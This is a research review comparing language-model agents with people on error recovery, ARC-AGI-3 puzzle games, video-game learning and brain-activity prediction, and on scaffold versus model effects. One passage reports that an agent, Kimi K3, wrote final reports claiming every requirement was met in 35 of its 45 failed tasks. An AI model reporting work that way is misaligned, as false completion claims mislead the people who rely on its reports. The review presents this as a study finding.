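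A new tool can also change the higher-level steps. Among the freelancers studied by Wang, Shao and colleagues, those who worked without AI matched one another on 84.0 per cent of steps. Those who handed whole tasks to an AI tool matched that group on only 40.3 per cent, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging instead. They may also have been less skilled, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. Their workflows were still less typical of human work than those of most of the agents.

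The 2025 agents could have used the mouse, so their choice of tool could be evidence of how they reason, but two workers who reason in the same way can also choose different tools if one writes code much faster. A person choosing between PowerPoint and a script has to consider how long the script would take to write. A designer who could produce 100 lines of working code in a few seconds might choose the script too.

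Differences in tools explain other findings less convincingly. An agent that can't read a bill can still report the problem, so its tools did not force it to invent the figures. Codex and the human competitors all worked in code, yet people went back to old ideas and Codex almost never did. The way the scaffold stores earlier work could still explain this difference, since Codex kept no history of its abandoned branches. If clicking and running a script count as basic operations, a person who does one and an agent that does the other cannot be strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense. They could still share a strategy at a higher level, which is more useful to test.

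### What a fair test would hold constant

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is a good starting point because it changed the tools while keeping the goals, starting files and checks the same. Adding people would give four groups, with people and agents each using either a screen or text commands. If the interface affected people and agents in the same way, and most of the difference between them disappeared when they used the same one, that difference would probably be due to equipment.

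People and agents can be compared fairly on the same interface only if both are used to it. In the dataset of everyday tasks, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3 per cent of tasks under normal conditions, 41.7 per cent with only a keyboard, and 28.3 per cent with a magnified view that showed part of the screen. Sighted people would probably also struggle if they had to switch to a screen reader without practice. Both would therefore need time to learn the tools, as well as the same instructions, access to help and reward for a correct result. Some experiments with games come closer to this, because people and agents choose from the same few moves.

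The test would also need several people per task, to show how much human methods vary. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compared the commands in agents' successful solutions with those in reference solutions and found a median overlap of 21.4 per cent. Two experienced programmers' commands might overlap just as little, so this figure alone doesn't show that agents work differently from people.

Memory would be the hardest thing to equalise between people and agents. For the compiled programs, researchers could give people a permanent, searchable display of every function they had opened, and give agents a prompt that held only a few functions at a time. If people stopped returning to functions and agents started to, the original difference would come from how much each could keep in view. If people still returned to functions already on the display, they would be getting something from a second reading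 that the agents either did not need or did not look for.

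## Recovering from errors and learning unfamiliar games

Reviewing earlier work is most useful after something has gone wrong. An agent often has the full record of its failed attempt in the prompt, which might give it an advantage over a person, but it still has to work out why the attempt failed and then act differently. Games without instructions require this repeatedly, because a player who doesn't know the rules will keep guessing them wrong.

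### Reflection modules and second attempts

A reflection module makes the model explain a failure before it tries again. Reflexion, the 2023 system that produced the note about the missing dishwasher, works this way. The scaffold first needs a sign of failure, such as a failed test. It then sends the model the record of the attempt, prompts it to explain what went wrong and what to change, and adds the reply to the next prompt. In the calendar example, the note might be that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The scaffold doesn't enforce the note, so the model may write a correct diagnosis and then not follow it.

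*TEC* (Zhang, Zhan et al., 2026) compares how people and agents recover from wrong answers. Forty-six people, mostly university students, searched the web for answers to 58 factual questions that an earlier AI system had got wrong. After a wrong answer, participants watched a replay of their browsing, filled in a form with a diagnosis and a plan, and tried again. They could give up after five wrong answers. The language models received the same questions and a record of their previous attempt, which they also had to reflect on.

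| | Right first time | Right within five attempts | Recovered after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.6% | 88.9% | 74.5% |
| Agent that searches and reads pages | 58.6% | 79.3% | 50.0% |
| Model given search results | 50.0% | 72.4% | 44.8% |
| Agent that controls a browser | 36.8% | 59.6% | 37.1% |
| Model without search | 34.5% | 55.2% | 31.6% |

The best agent did as well as people on the first attempt but recovered from only half of its errors. It got 24 questions wrong at first and later answered 12 of them correctly, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Because everyone had to reflect, the experiment can't show how much reflection helped. Some recoveries would have happened without it, since each new attempt is another chance to find the right page.

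The difference between people and the models is clearer in their searches. With each attempt, people's queries moved further in meaning from the original question, while the models mostly reworded theirs. One question was who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". The answer is Tamara Drasin, who sang it on Broadway in 1933. One participant first named Gertrude Niesen, another early singer of the song, then decided they had misread the question, searched further and got it right. The model given search results found the name "Tamara" but alternated between her and Niesen for five attempts and never gave the surname Drasin. The browser agent answered "Niesen" three times before it tried something else.

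All the results in the table come from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which recovered less often with every method. Both were far behind the best models of 2026, so the gap in recovery may not apply to current agents.

### Right diagnosis, failed repair

Coding agents can also identify a fault correctly but fail to fix it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) studied runs of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on real bugs from GitHub. Failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones and varied more in length, but the agents still found the right files 72 to 81 per cent of the time in failed runs.

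Harder bugs could make runs both longer and more likely to fail, so length alone doesn't show that an agent was stuck. Individual cases are more informative. In one, Pylint, a program that checks Python code, failed to skip files the user had told it to ignore. All three agents worked out that Pylint applied the user's setting too late. OpenHands fixed the bug by changing the function that collects the files so that it could read the setting. SWE-agent's first edit made Pylint ignore every file. The agent then debugged and wrote tests, but never gave the function access to the setting. Prometheus kept reading code to find out how the settings worked until it reached a limit, and never wrote a patch.

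In another case, from the web framework Django, SWE-agent and OpenHands failed earlier. Both reproduced the bug but misjudged what kind of problem it was, and OpenHands wrote increasingly complicated code as it ran into difficulties. Prometheus solved it with a small change in the style of the existing code. Majgaonkar and colleagues conclude that agents need a way to abandon unproductive lines of reasoning. They did not compare the agents with human programmers. On ARC puzzles, models also tended to write more when they failed, while people's failed attempts were shorter than their successful ones.

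### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) has since tested much stronger models on problems where early guesses are often wrong. It is a set of 135 puzzle games from the non-profit that also made the ARC puzzles. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game starts with an easy level that teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine several rules.

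The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for level *l* is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level score is

*S*ₗ = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

Squaring the ratio penalises extra actions heavily, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1 per cent. The score for the whole game is an average weighted by level number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

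Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent completes the first four in 20, 25, 40 and 20 actions and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 1 and 0, and its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 0.47.

The limit for completing four levels is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, so it makes no difference here.

The human baseline comes from members of the public, who could attempt each game only once. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two completed it. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve every game therefore doesn't mean a typical person can. According to the figures in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 plays of the 25 public games (42 per cent) ended in a complete solution, and the hidden games are harder. All 10 people who played one public game solved it, but only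 2 of 14 solved another.

For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. People received $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for saving moves, so trying things out quickly was a sensible way to learn. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning between two moves without lowering its score. The measure is therefore fairest for comparing how much experience of the game each player needed, and it doesn't capture how much thinking they did.

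### GPT-6 Astra's results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need in later turns. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

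| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference, and Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from keeping more of the game's history. Neither scaffold puts the model in a person's position, because people don't have to write down everything they want to remember, but they also can't remember a long game as reliably as a scaffold stores it.

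At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

Astra was thus more efficient than people, which is different from learning as they do. If an agent's action counts had the same distribution as those of successful players, it would beat the median on about half the levels. ARC Prize's score hides this difference because it is capped at 100 per cent, which an agent gets by matching the baseline on every level.

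The result is still good evidence that a leading agent can correct its mistakes quickly, at least when the rules are fixed and it sees the effect of each move immediately. If Astra had stuck to wrong guesses, as the browser agent stuck to Niesen, it would have taken many more actions. Mistakes are harder to correct in web searches, because the agent can't tell from a wrong answer which page or assumption was at fault.

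Astra's notes also show how it represented the games. In one game it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each pair stood for the colour of a moving part. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in the same shorthand. People may form similar plans, but the human participants had no notepad, so there are no human notes to compare with Astra's.

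### Custom tools and specialised harnesses

In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat, for patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen. Such programs can test hundreds of moves without making them in the game. The human participants had no such tools, so results with PRO-LONG measure the model and its software together.

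Other developers built harnesses specifically for the games. A team at Duke University designed one that let the model run code to search its history. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one public game but stayed at 0 on another. Of the 14 people who tried that second game, 12 also failed to beat it. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that a harness tuned to a few games does not reliably help with new ones, and it keeps such systems off its official leaderboard.

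Later harnesses worked on many more games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. A wrong prediction shows that the rules need revising, so error correction is part of the procedure. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98 per cent on the public games. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score, whereas the people who set the baseline had one attempt.

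NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump, from 30 to 100 per cent, for Claude Opus 5 in its AVO harness. Large gains don't always require a specialised harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved with two general-purpose settings, which kept its reasoning and compacted its context. The Decoder gives the new score as 38.3 per cent, ahead of 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The two scores may come from different sets of games, though. Sol had earlier scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones, and 38.3 per cent is roughly triple only the public score.

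### People and models in the same video games

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at whether models learn games as people do. They used recordings of 32 people playing simple video games in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Each person played six games of nine levels, with a minute per level. All the objects appeared as plain coloured squares with abstract symbols, so participants had to learn by playing which one they controlled, which were dangerous and how to win. In Bait, for example, the player pushes boxes into deadly holes to make a safe path, picks up a key and takes it to a door. In later levels, the player first has to make the key by pushing metal into a mould.

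Eight reasoning models from the Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek families played the same games with the colours and positions of objects written out as text. Their prompt contained general hints about such games but not the rules. They had three rivals, each representing a different theory of learning:

- DDQN learns from rewards which actions pay off, without predicting what will happen next.
- EfficientZero also learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to plan.
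- EMPA starts with a list of the kinds of rule such games can have, uses Bayesian inference to estimate which ones apply, and plans in a simulation.

Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player took before first winning a level, including steps in failed attempts. They then measured how far each system's spread of step counts was from the human spread on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means identical.

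| Player | Distance from people in steps to first win | Median steps for later wins on the same level |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 |

The reasoning models discovered how to win about as quickly as people, and DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to matching their speed. DDQN and EfficientZero needed far more practice, which is unsurprising because they began with no prior knowledge. People and reasoning models both start a new game knowing that keys open doors and that some moving things are dangerous, even if nobody has labelled the squares.

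The close match covers only levels that the models won. People won 75 per cent of all levels and the models between 11 and 65 per cent. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a model had to win twice in a row to move on, whereas people moved on after a minute whatever happened. A model that got stuck early therefore never reached the later levels. In a supplementary table, DeepSeek V3.2's rate is 87 per cent instead of 65, probably because the table leaves out levels the model never reached.

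In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 learned a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda* from scratch. It began with more than 12,000 characters of reasoning, largely about which object it controlled. It chose "up", saw the dark blue object move up, and concluded that it was dark blue. After its first win, it worked out that it had to carry the orange object to the green one. Later it touched a gold object and died. It noted that gold had sounded like treasure, then began treating the object as an enemy. The correction was sensible, but the mistake came from reading the word "gold" in a text description, and a person looking at a yellow square might not have made that association.

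The written reasoning was important for learning the games. When the researchers turned it off and gave the models only past observations and actions, DeepSeek V3.2 won 18 per cent of levels instead of 65. None of the eight models won more than 31 per cent in this condition.

### Fast learning and rigid repetition

After a first win, people usually repeated the level by a shorter route, as did EMPA and EfficientZero. Some reasoning models instead replayed the winning moves exactly, even after writing in their reasoning that a shorter route existed. One went to the door, then to the key and back to the door, although it could have fetched the key first. On levels where other characters moved at random, the smaller models also failed to react when those characters were in new positions. This habit was weaker in the larger Qwen3.5 models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

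A score based only on the first win would not show this difference. If a person and a model both take 70 steps to win, they look equally good at discovery. On the next attempt, the person may win in 32 steps because they learned the rule, while the model repeats its 70-step route. Players can also differ in how they recover from failure, since a player that is good at choosing a first idea may be bad at abandoning it when it doesn't work.

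One agent could therefore combine high efficiency, human-like discovery and unhuman recovery, but in these experiments they came from different systems. Astra was the most efficient, DeepSeek V4-Pro was closest to people in discovery, and the poor recovery in *TEC* came from much weaker models. Exact repetition faded in larger models, so poor recovery may also be a limit of weak models rather than of language-model agents in general. *TEC*'s questions would test this better than more puzzle games would, because people changed their searches on those questions and the agents didn't.

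### Predicting brain activity

To compare the models with the brain, Botos and colleagues had them read descriptions of the games people had played in the scanner. At each moment, they recorded the model's activations after it had read the current state of the game and before it had written anything. They fitted a statistical model that used these activations to predict activity at each point in the brain, and tested it on held-out levels. They controlled for button presses, the passage of time, and which game and level the person was playing.

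The reasoning models predicted brain activity about ten times better than DDQN, EfficientZero or a numerical encoding of EMPA's rules. The encoding left out how EMPA explores and plans, so the comparison doesn't test EMPA as a whole. The reasoning models' best correlations were in the visual areas, at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the best rival. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in the signal. Botos and colleagues point out that fMRI signals are noisy and that studies of people listening to stories report correlations in the same range. Nobody knows how high a perfect model could score, because no two people played the same game in the same way and the researchers couldn't measure how consistent the brain's response was.

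Several checks narrowed down what the correlations measure. Networks of the same design with random weights did more than six times worse, so the result depends on what the models had learned in training. Shuffling the order of the activations also weakened the predictions, which means the activations followed the game from moment to moment. But adding hints about the rules to the prompt or removing 90 per cent of the game's history made little difference, even though a player needs that history to work out the rules. Botos and colleagues conclude that the correlations come from how the models represent the current state of the game, not from later planning or reasoning.

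Part of that conclusion follows from the study's design, because the researchers recorded the models' activations before the models began reasoning. Activations recorded during reasoning might predict brain activity better or worse. The model that best predicted brain activity, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was not the best player, so a good match with the brain doesn't mean that a model plays well or learns as people do.

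Predicting brain activity from a model's activations can show that the activations contain information related to what the brain represents, but not that the model uses this information to choose a move. Only interfering with both the model and the brain could show that they have the same causal organisation.

Comparing planning directly will be difficult even without such interference. Botos and colleagues want models to play for themselves during the comparison, but the games diverge too quickly. On one level of Bait, half of the participants had made a unique sequence of moves within four steps. A model choosing its own moves would soon reach a different screen from the person in the scanner, and no brain recording would correspond to the model's screen.

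## Whether the scaffold or the model produces the behaviour

The eight reasoning models that learned video games alongside people all played from the same kind of prompt, so the differences between them came from the models. In the machine-learning competitions, Codex and MLEvolve ran on the same language model, but MLEvolve changed direction far more often than people did and Codex far less often, so that difference came from the scaffolds. When an agent behaves in a human way, the cause could be how its scaffold divides the work, or it could be the model, which learned from human writing and might behave much the same without the division.

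### Designs that separate the two

Researchers can run one model in several scaffolds, run several models in one scaffold, or remove or relabel a single module while leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose an agent always reproduces a bug before fixing it. If it still does so when the scaffold is only a command line, but stops when researchers swap in another model, the behaviour probably comes from the model. If it stops when they delete the planning module's instructions, those instructions were producing the behaviour.

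These designs also need reruns, because agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice. A developer who moves a model to a new scaffold and sees 6 of 45 results change has learned very little if 6 would also have changed in a rerun on the old scaffold.

### Traits that follow the model

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that a model keeps across different tasks. They collected 345,667 public trajectories from 21 benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. They used GPT-OSS-120B to label every step with the kinds of action it contained, such as planning, reasoning or executing, and a word-counting program to measure the agents' language. This produced 318 candidate features, such as how often planning follows an evaluation.

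Zhao and colleagues counted a feature as a trait if it passed three tests. Its values had to be similar across separate batches of a model's runs on the same kind of task, differences between models had to carry over to some extent from one kind of task to another, and at least 10 per cent of the variation had to lie between models. Seventy-nine features passed, and the researchers grouped those that rose and fell together into six factors: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. A planful model states its next move at almost every step. Despite its name, the "responsible" factor mostly reflects words such as "we", "you" and "please".

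Before running the tests, they fitted each feature's value *y* in a trajectory as

*y* = μ + α(task) + β(scaffold) + γ(model) + *e*,

where μ is a constant and *e* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. They then subtracted α and β. The traits are therefore differences that remain between models once the average effects of task and scaffold are gone. Zhao and colleagues do not report how large those effects were, so their results cannot show whether the model matters more than the scaffold.

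After the subtraction, the model accounted for only 24 per cent of the remaining variation in how much of a trajectory was planning. The rest lay between runs of the same model, and some of it could come from particular pairings of model and scaffold, which the equation has no term for. Zhao and colleagues found that the two factors based on actions were almost unchanged when they left out any one kind of task, but they did not repeat this check for scaffolds. They also excluded runs with several agents, where the division of labour is most obvious.

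The action labels are a weak point. A person and GPT-OSS-120B both labelled 56 steps. The person found planning in 11 and GPT-OSS-120B in 22, and agreement across all the labels was low (a kappa of 0.30). Random mistakes would tend to hide differences between models, but if GPT-OSS-120B counts any sentence beginning "I'll now" as planning, the planful factor partly measures phrasing. The language factors do not have this problem.

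Zhao and colleagues had no human trajectories, but they compared the factors with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. Models that described themselves as conscientious were hardly more planful (a correlation of 0.12), and none of the expected links was statistically significant. In people, such correlations are around 0.30. A model can thus have steady habits that its self-description does not predict and that need not resemble human habits.

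### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) supplied the missing reruns. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three widely used scaffolds on real software bugs. mini-SWE-agent has a single command-line tool and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Claude Code has many tools, automatic compaction and about 16,600 tokens of these. OpenCode is in between. The table gives typical results for the 45 hardest bugs. File overlap is the number of files that both runs edited divided by the number that either edited, so 1 means they edited the same files.

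| Difference between two runs | Bugs with a different outcome | File overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| Scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| Model | 26% | 0.74 |

Changing the scaffold made about as much difference as running the same agent again. Changing the model made a bigger difference, but the file overlap was still high, presumably because the bug largely determines which files need editing. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36 or 37 of the 45 bugs, compared with 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

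Other comparisons with recent models support the same conclusion. On research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.3 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, 64.6 in Hermes Agent and 62.2 in Claude Code, according to *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026). *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in three scaffold settings. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), the choice of scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a much larger effect on how long it took.

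There are also large exceptions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, gave 63 hard command-line tasks to five models in four scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 completed 57 per cent of them in OpenHands and 30 per cent in PI, a much leaner scaffold. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 per cent in OpenHands and 60 per cent in PI, so the two models' ranking reversed. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, but Claude's drop of 17 tasks seems too large to be run-to-run variation, since none of Liu and Han's reruns on the 45 hardest bugs differed by more than three. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 34-point gap between two scaffolds for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

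When researchers found the cause of such gaps, it was usually mundane. PI puts no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can use up the whole run, though GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue after a reply hit the length limit. These effects come from the scaffold, but they have nothing to do with whether its components resemble parts of a mind.

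### Teams with roles and single agents

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a pure relabelling experiment. In one condition, three copies of one model worked in turn on mathematics problems as Planner, Executor and Reviewer. In another, all three received the same prompt, with no roles, and each gave its current best answer. When the third agent approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator that had the solution. The evaluator returned a verdict, and a hint if the answer was wrong.

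The roles changed how the agents behaved. With roles, all three agents wrote their own final answer in at most 12 per cent of first rounds, whichever model was used. Without roles, they did so in at least 88 per cent, although the prompt's request for an answer explains some of that. But the team's first submitted answer was no more accurate with roles than without.

With the model gemma-4, the team without roles went on to correct 61 per cent of its wrong first answers, and the team with roles only 22 per cent. This was mostly because the Reviewer refused to submit answers, so its team received fewer hints, and not because the roles made the agents worse at revising. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted an answer every round regardless, on 400 of the problems, recovery rose from 20 to 61 per cent. With a Reviewer, the team had asked for outside help less often, an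 effect that a reader would be unlikely to guess from the diagram.

A team also makes more model calls than a single agent, so it should be compared with a single agent that is allowed as much computation. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, used an automatic search to improve the prompts of either a single agent or a team of planner, executor and critic, with the same number of calls for each search. The team succeeded in 76.9 per cent of 134 household games and the single agent in 75.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per game. The search found nothing worth adding to the planner's or critic's prompt. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat teams in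 three model families when both could write the same amount of reasoning. Its explanation is that each handover between agents can lose information that a single agent would still have.

Teams do help when the work can proceed in parallel. In *RoboTeam* (2026), where agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol controlled groups of robot arms, three kinds of team completed 22 or 23 tasks within six hours, while a single agent completed 14. Given more time, all four systems completed 27 to 29. The added speed is a good reason to use a team, but dividing work between robot arms is quite different from dividing it between planning and criticism.

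### Whether stronger models absorb the planner and critic

Engineers added many modules to make up for weaknesses in earlier models. MAP's score fell sharply without its Monitor or its search, but it ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model that has learned to plan and check its work within its own reasoning may gain little from separate calls for the same jobs. The scaffold's modules would then explain less of the result.

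Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested this on 500 real bugs by removing the planner from a scaffold they had built. The planner was a list of steps that the model wrote and updated, and the scaffold showed the list to the model again before every call.

| Model | Fixed without planner | Fixed with planner | Median turns, without and with |
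|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | 5 and 40 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | Much the same |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | 108 and 74 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | 68 and 53 |

Only the smallest model fixed clearly more bugs with the planner. With it, 28 per cent of that model's runs ended before it had edited anything, compared with 69 per cent without it. For the two strongest models, the planner mainly reduced checking after the edit, which cut costs by about 30 per cent. In both cases the planner helped by changing when the model stopped, which is not quite what its name suggests.

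Zhao and colleagues' findings on traits also fit this account. With the average effect of the scaffold removed, newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), as we would expect if planning had moved into the model. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that a scaffold with planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 on the easiest computer tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by an average of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stronger models gained less.

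The range of published scores has also narrowed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores on real bugs from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent for GPT-4o in different scaffolds, from 33.6 to 53.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2 to 77.6 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But different teams reported these figures, and a model that already fixes three-quarters of the bugs has less room to improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) set out to test whether stronger models have smaller gaps between scaffolds on questions that need web searches and other tools. Its largest gap for a single model was still 28 points, according to *Mingbird* (2026).

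Absorption cannot be the whole explanation either, because the planner and critic still added nothing measurable when Dylan and colleagues used a model with only seven billion parameters, which had presumably absorbed very little. A second call to the same network with much the same text adds no new facts, however weak the network is.

### What a model cannot do by itself

Defenders of scaffolds can fairly reply that a model cannot learn whether a test passes by reasoning alone. Something has to run the test and return the result. When Yang and colleagues hid the evaluator's verdicts and hints from the team without roles, gemma-4's recovery rate fell from 61 to 5 per cent, and in most failed attempts the team kept repeating the same answer.

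Li and colleagues examined 192 signs of failure in paired runs and found that the model started the response in 180 cases without prompting from the scaffold. But it could respond only if the scaffold reported the failure. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image and wrote a script that never closed the image editor. The PI scaffold waited until the task's 40 minutes ran out. Another scaffold, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and returned a timeout message, and the model then worked out what was missing and finished the task.

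A reminder to check again was much less useful. openJiuwen prompts the model to review every requirement before it finishes, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read. Kimi K3 failed 45 of the 63 hard tasks there, and in 35 of those failures it wrote a final report stating that the work met every requirement. Having the same model review its work again is very different from running a test that can fail.

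Memory has a similar role. With room for only 32,000 tokens, Fan and colleagues' agents fixed bugs at a rate about 36 percentage points higher when the scaffold shortened old material than when it let the text overflow. At 128,000 tokens the gain was under 3 points. Shortening let runs continue for longer but hardly changed the order in which agents searched, edited and tested. In more than half of the settings that offered a tool for recovering the deleted text, agents never used it. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold kept more of its history, which is further evidence that storage still matters for strong models.

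### Success and human likeness

Almost all of these experiments measured success, and a few also looked at behaviour. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed a bank's rules of conduct. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly with a reviewer module and 82.1 per cent when it had to search for the policy. The scaffold had no detectable effect on another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that a new scaffold often changes the kind of failure more than the number of failures. A comparison with human reasoning would need data on the kinds of failure, but neither study compared its agents with people.

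Task success is a poor measure of human likeness, because one can fall as the other rises. Compactor, the memory with four slots, made models' digit recall more like people's by making them remember fewer digits. This result and the contrast between Codex and MLEvolve are the clearest signs that a scaffold can change how human an agent looks while the model stays the same. In Generative Agents, agents without reflections and plans were rated less believable, but this is weaker evidence because the ratings covered only finished answers.

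Swapping models also cannot show that a human-like habit comes from human writing, because all these models learned from human writing and most then had further training on tasks. Researchers could instead run versions of one model from before and after that further training in the same scaffold, and see whether the later version's mistakes are more or less like those of programmers working on the same bugs. They would need several programmers for each bug and several runs of each agent, since results vary a good deal between programmers and between runs.
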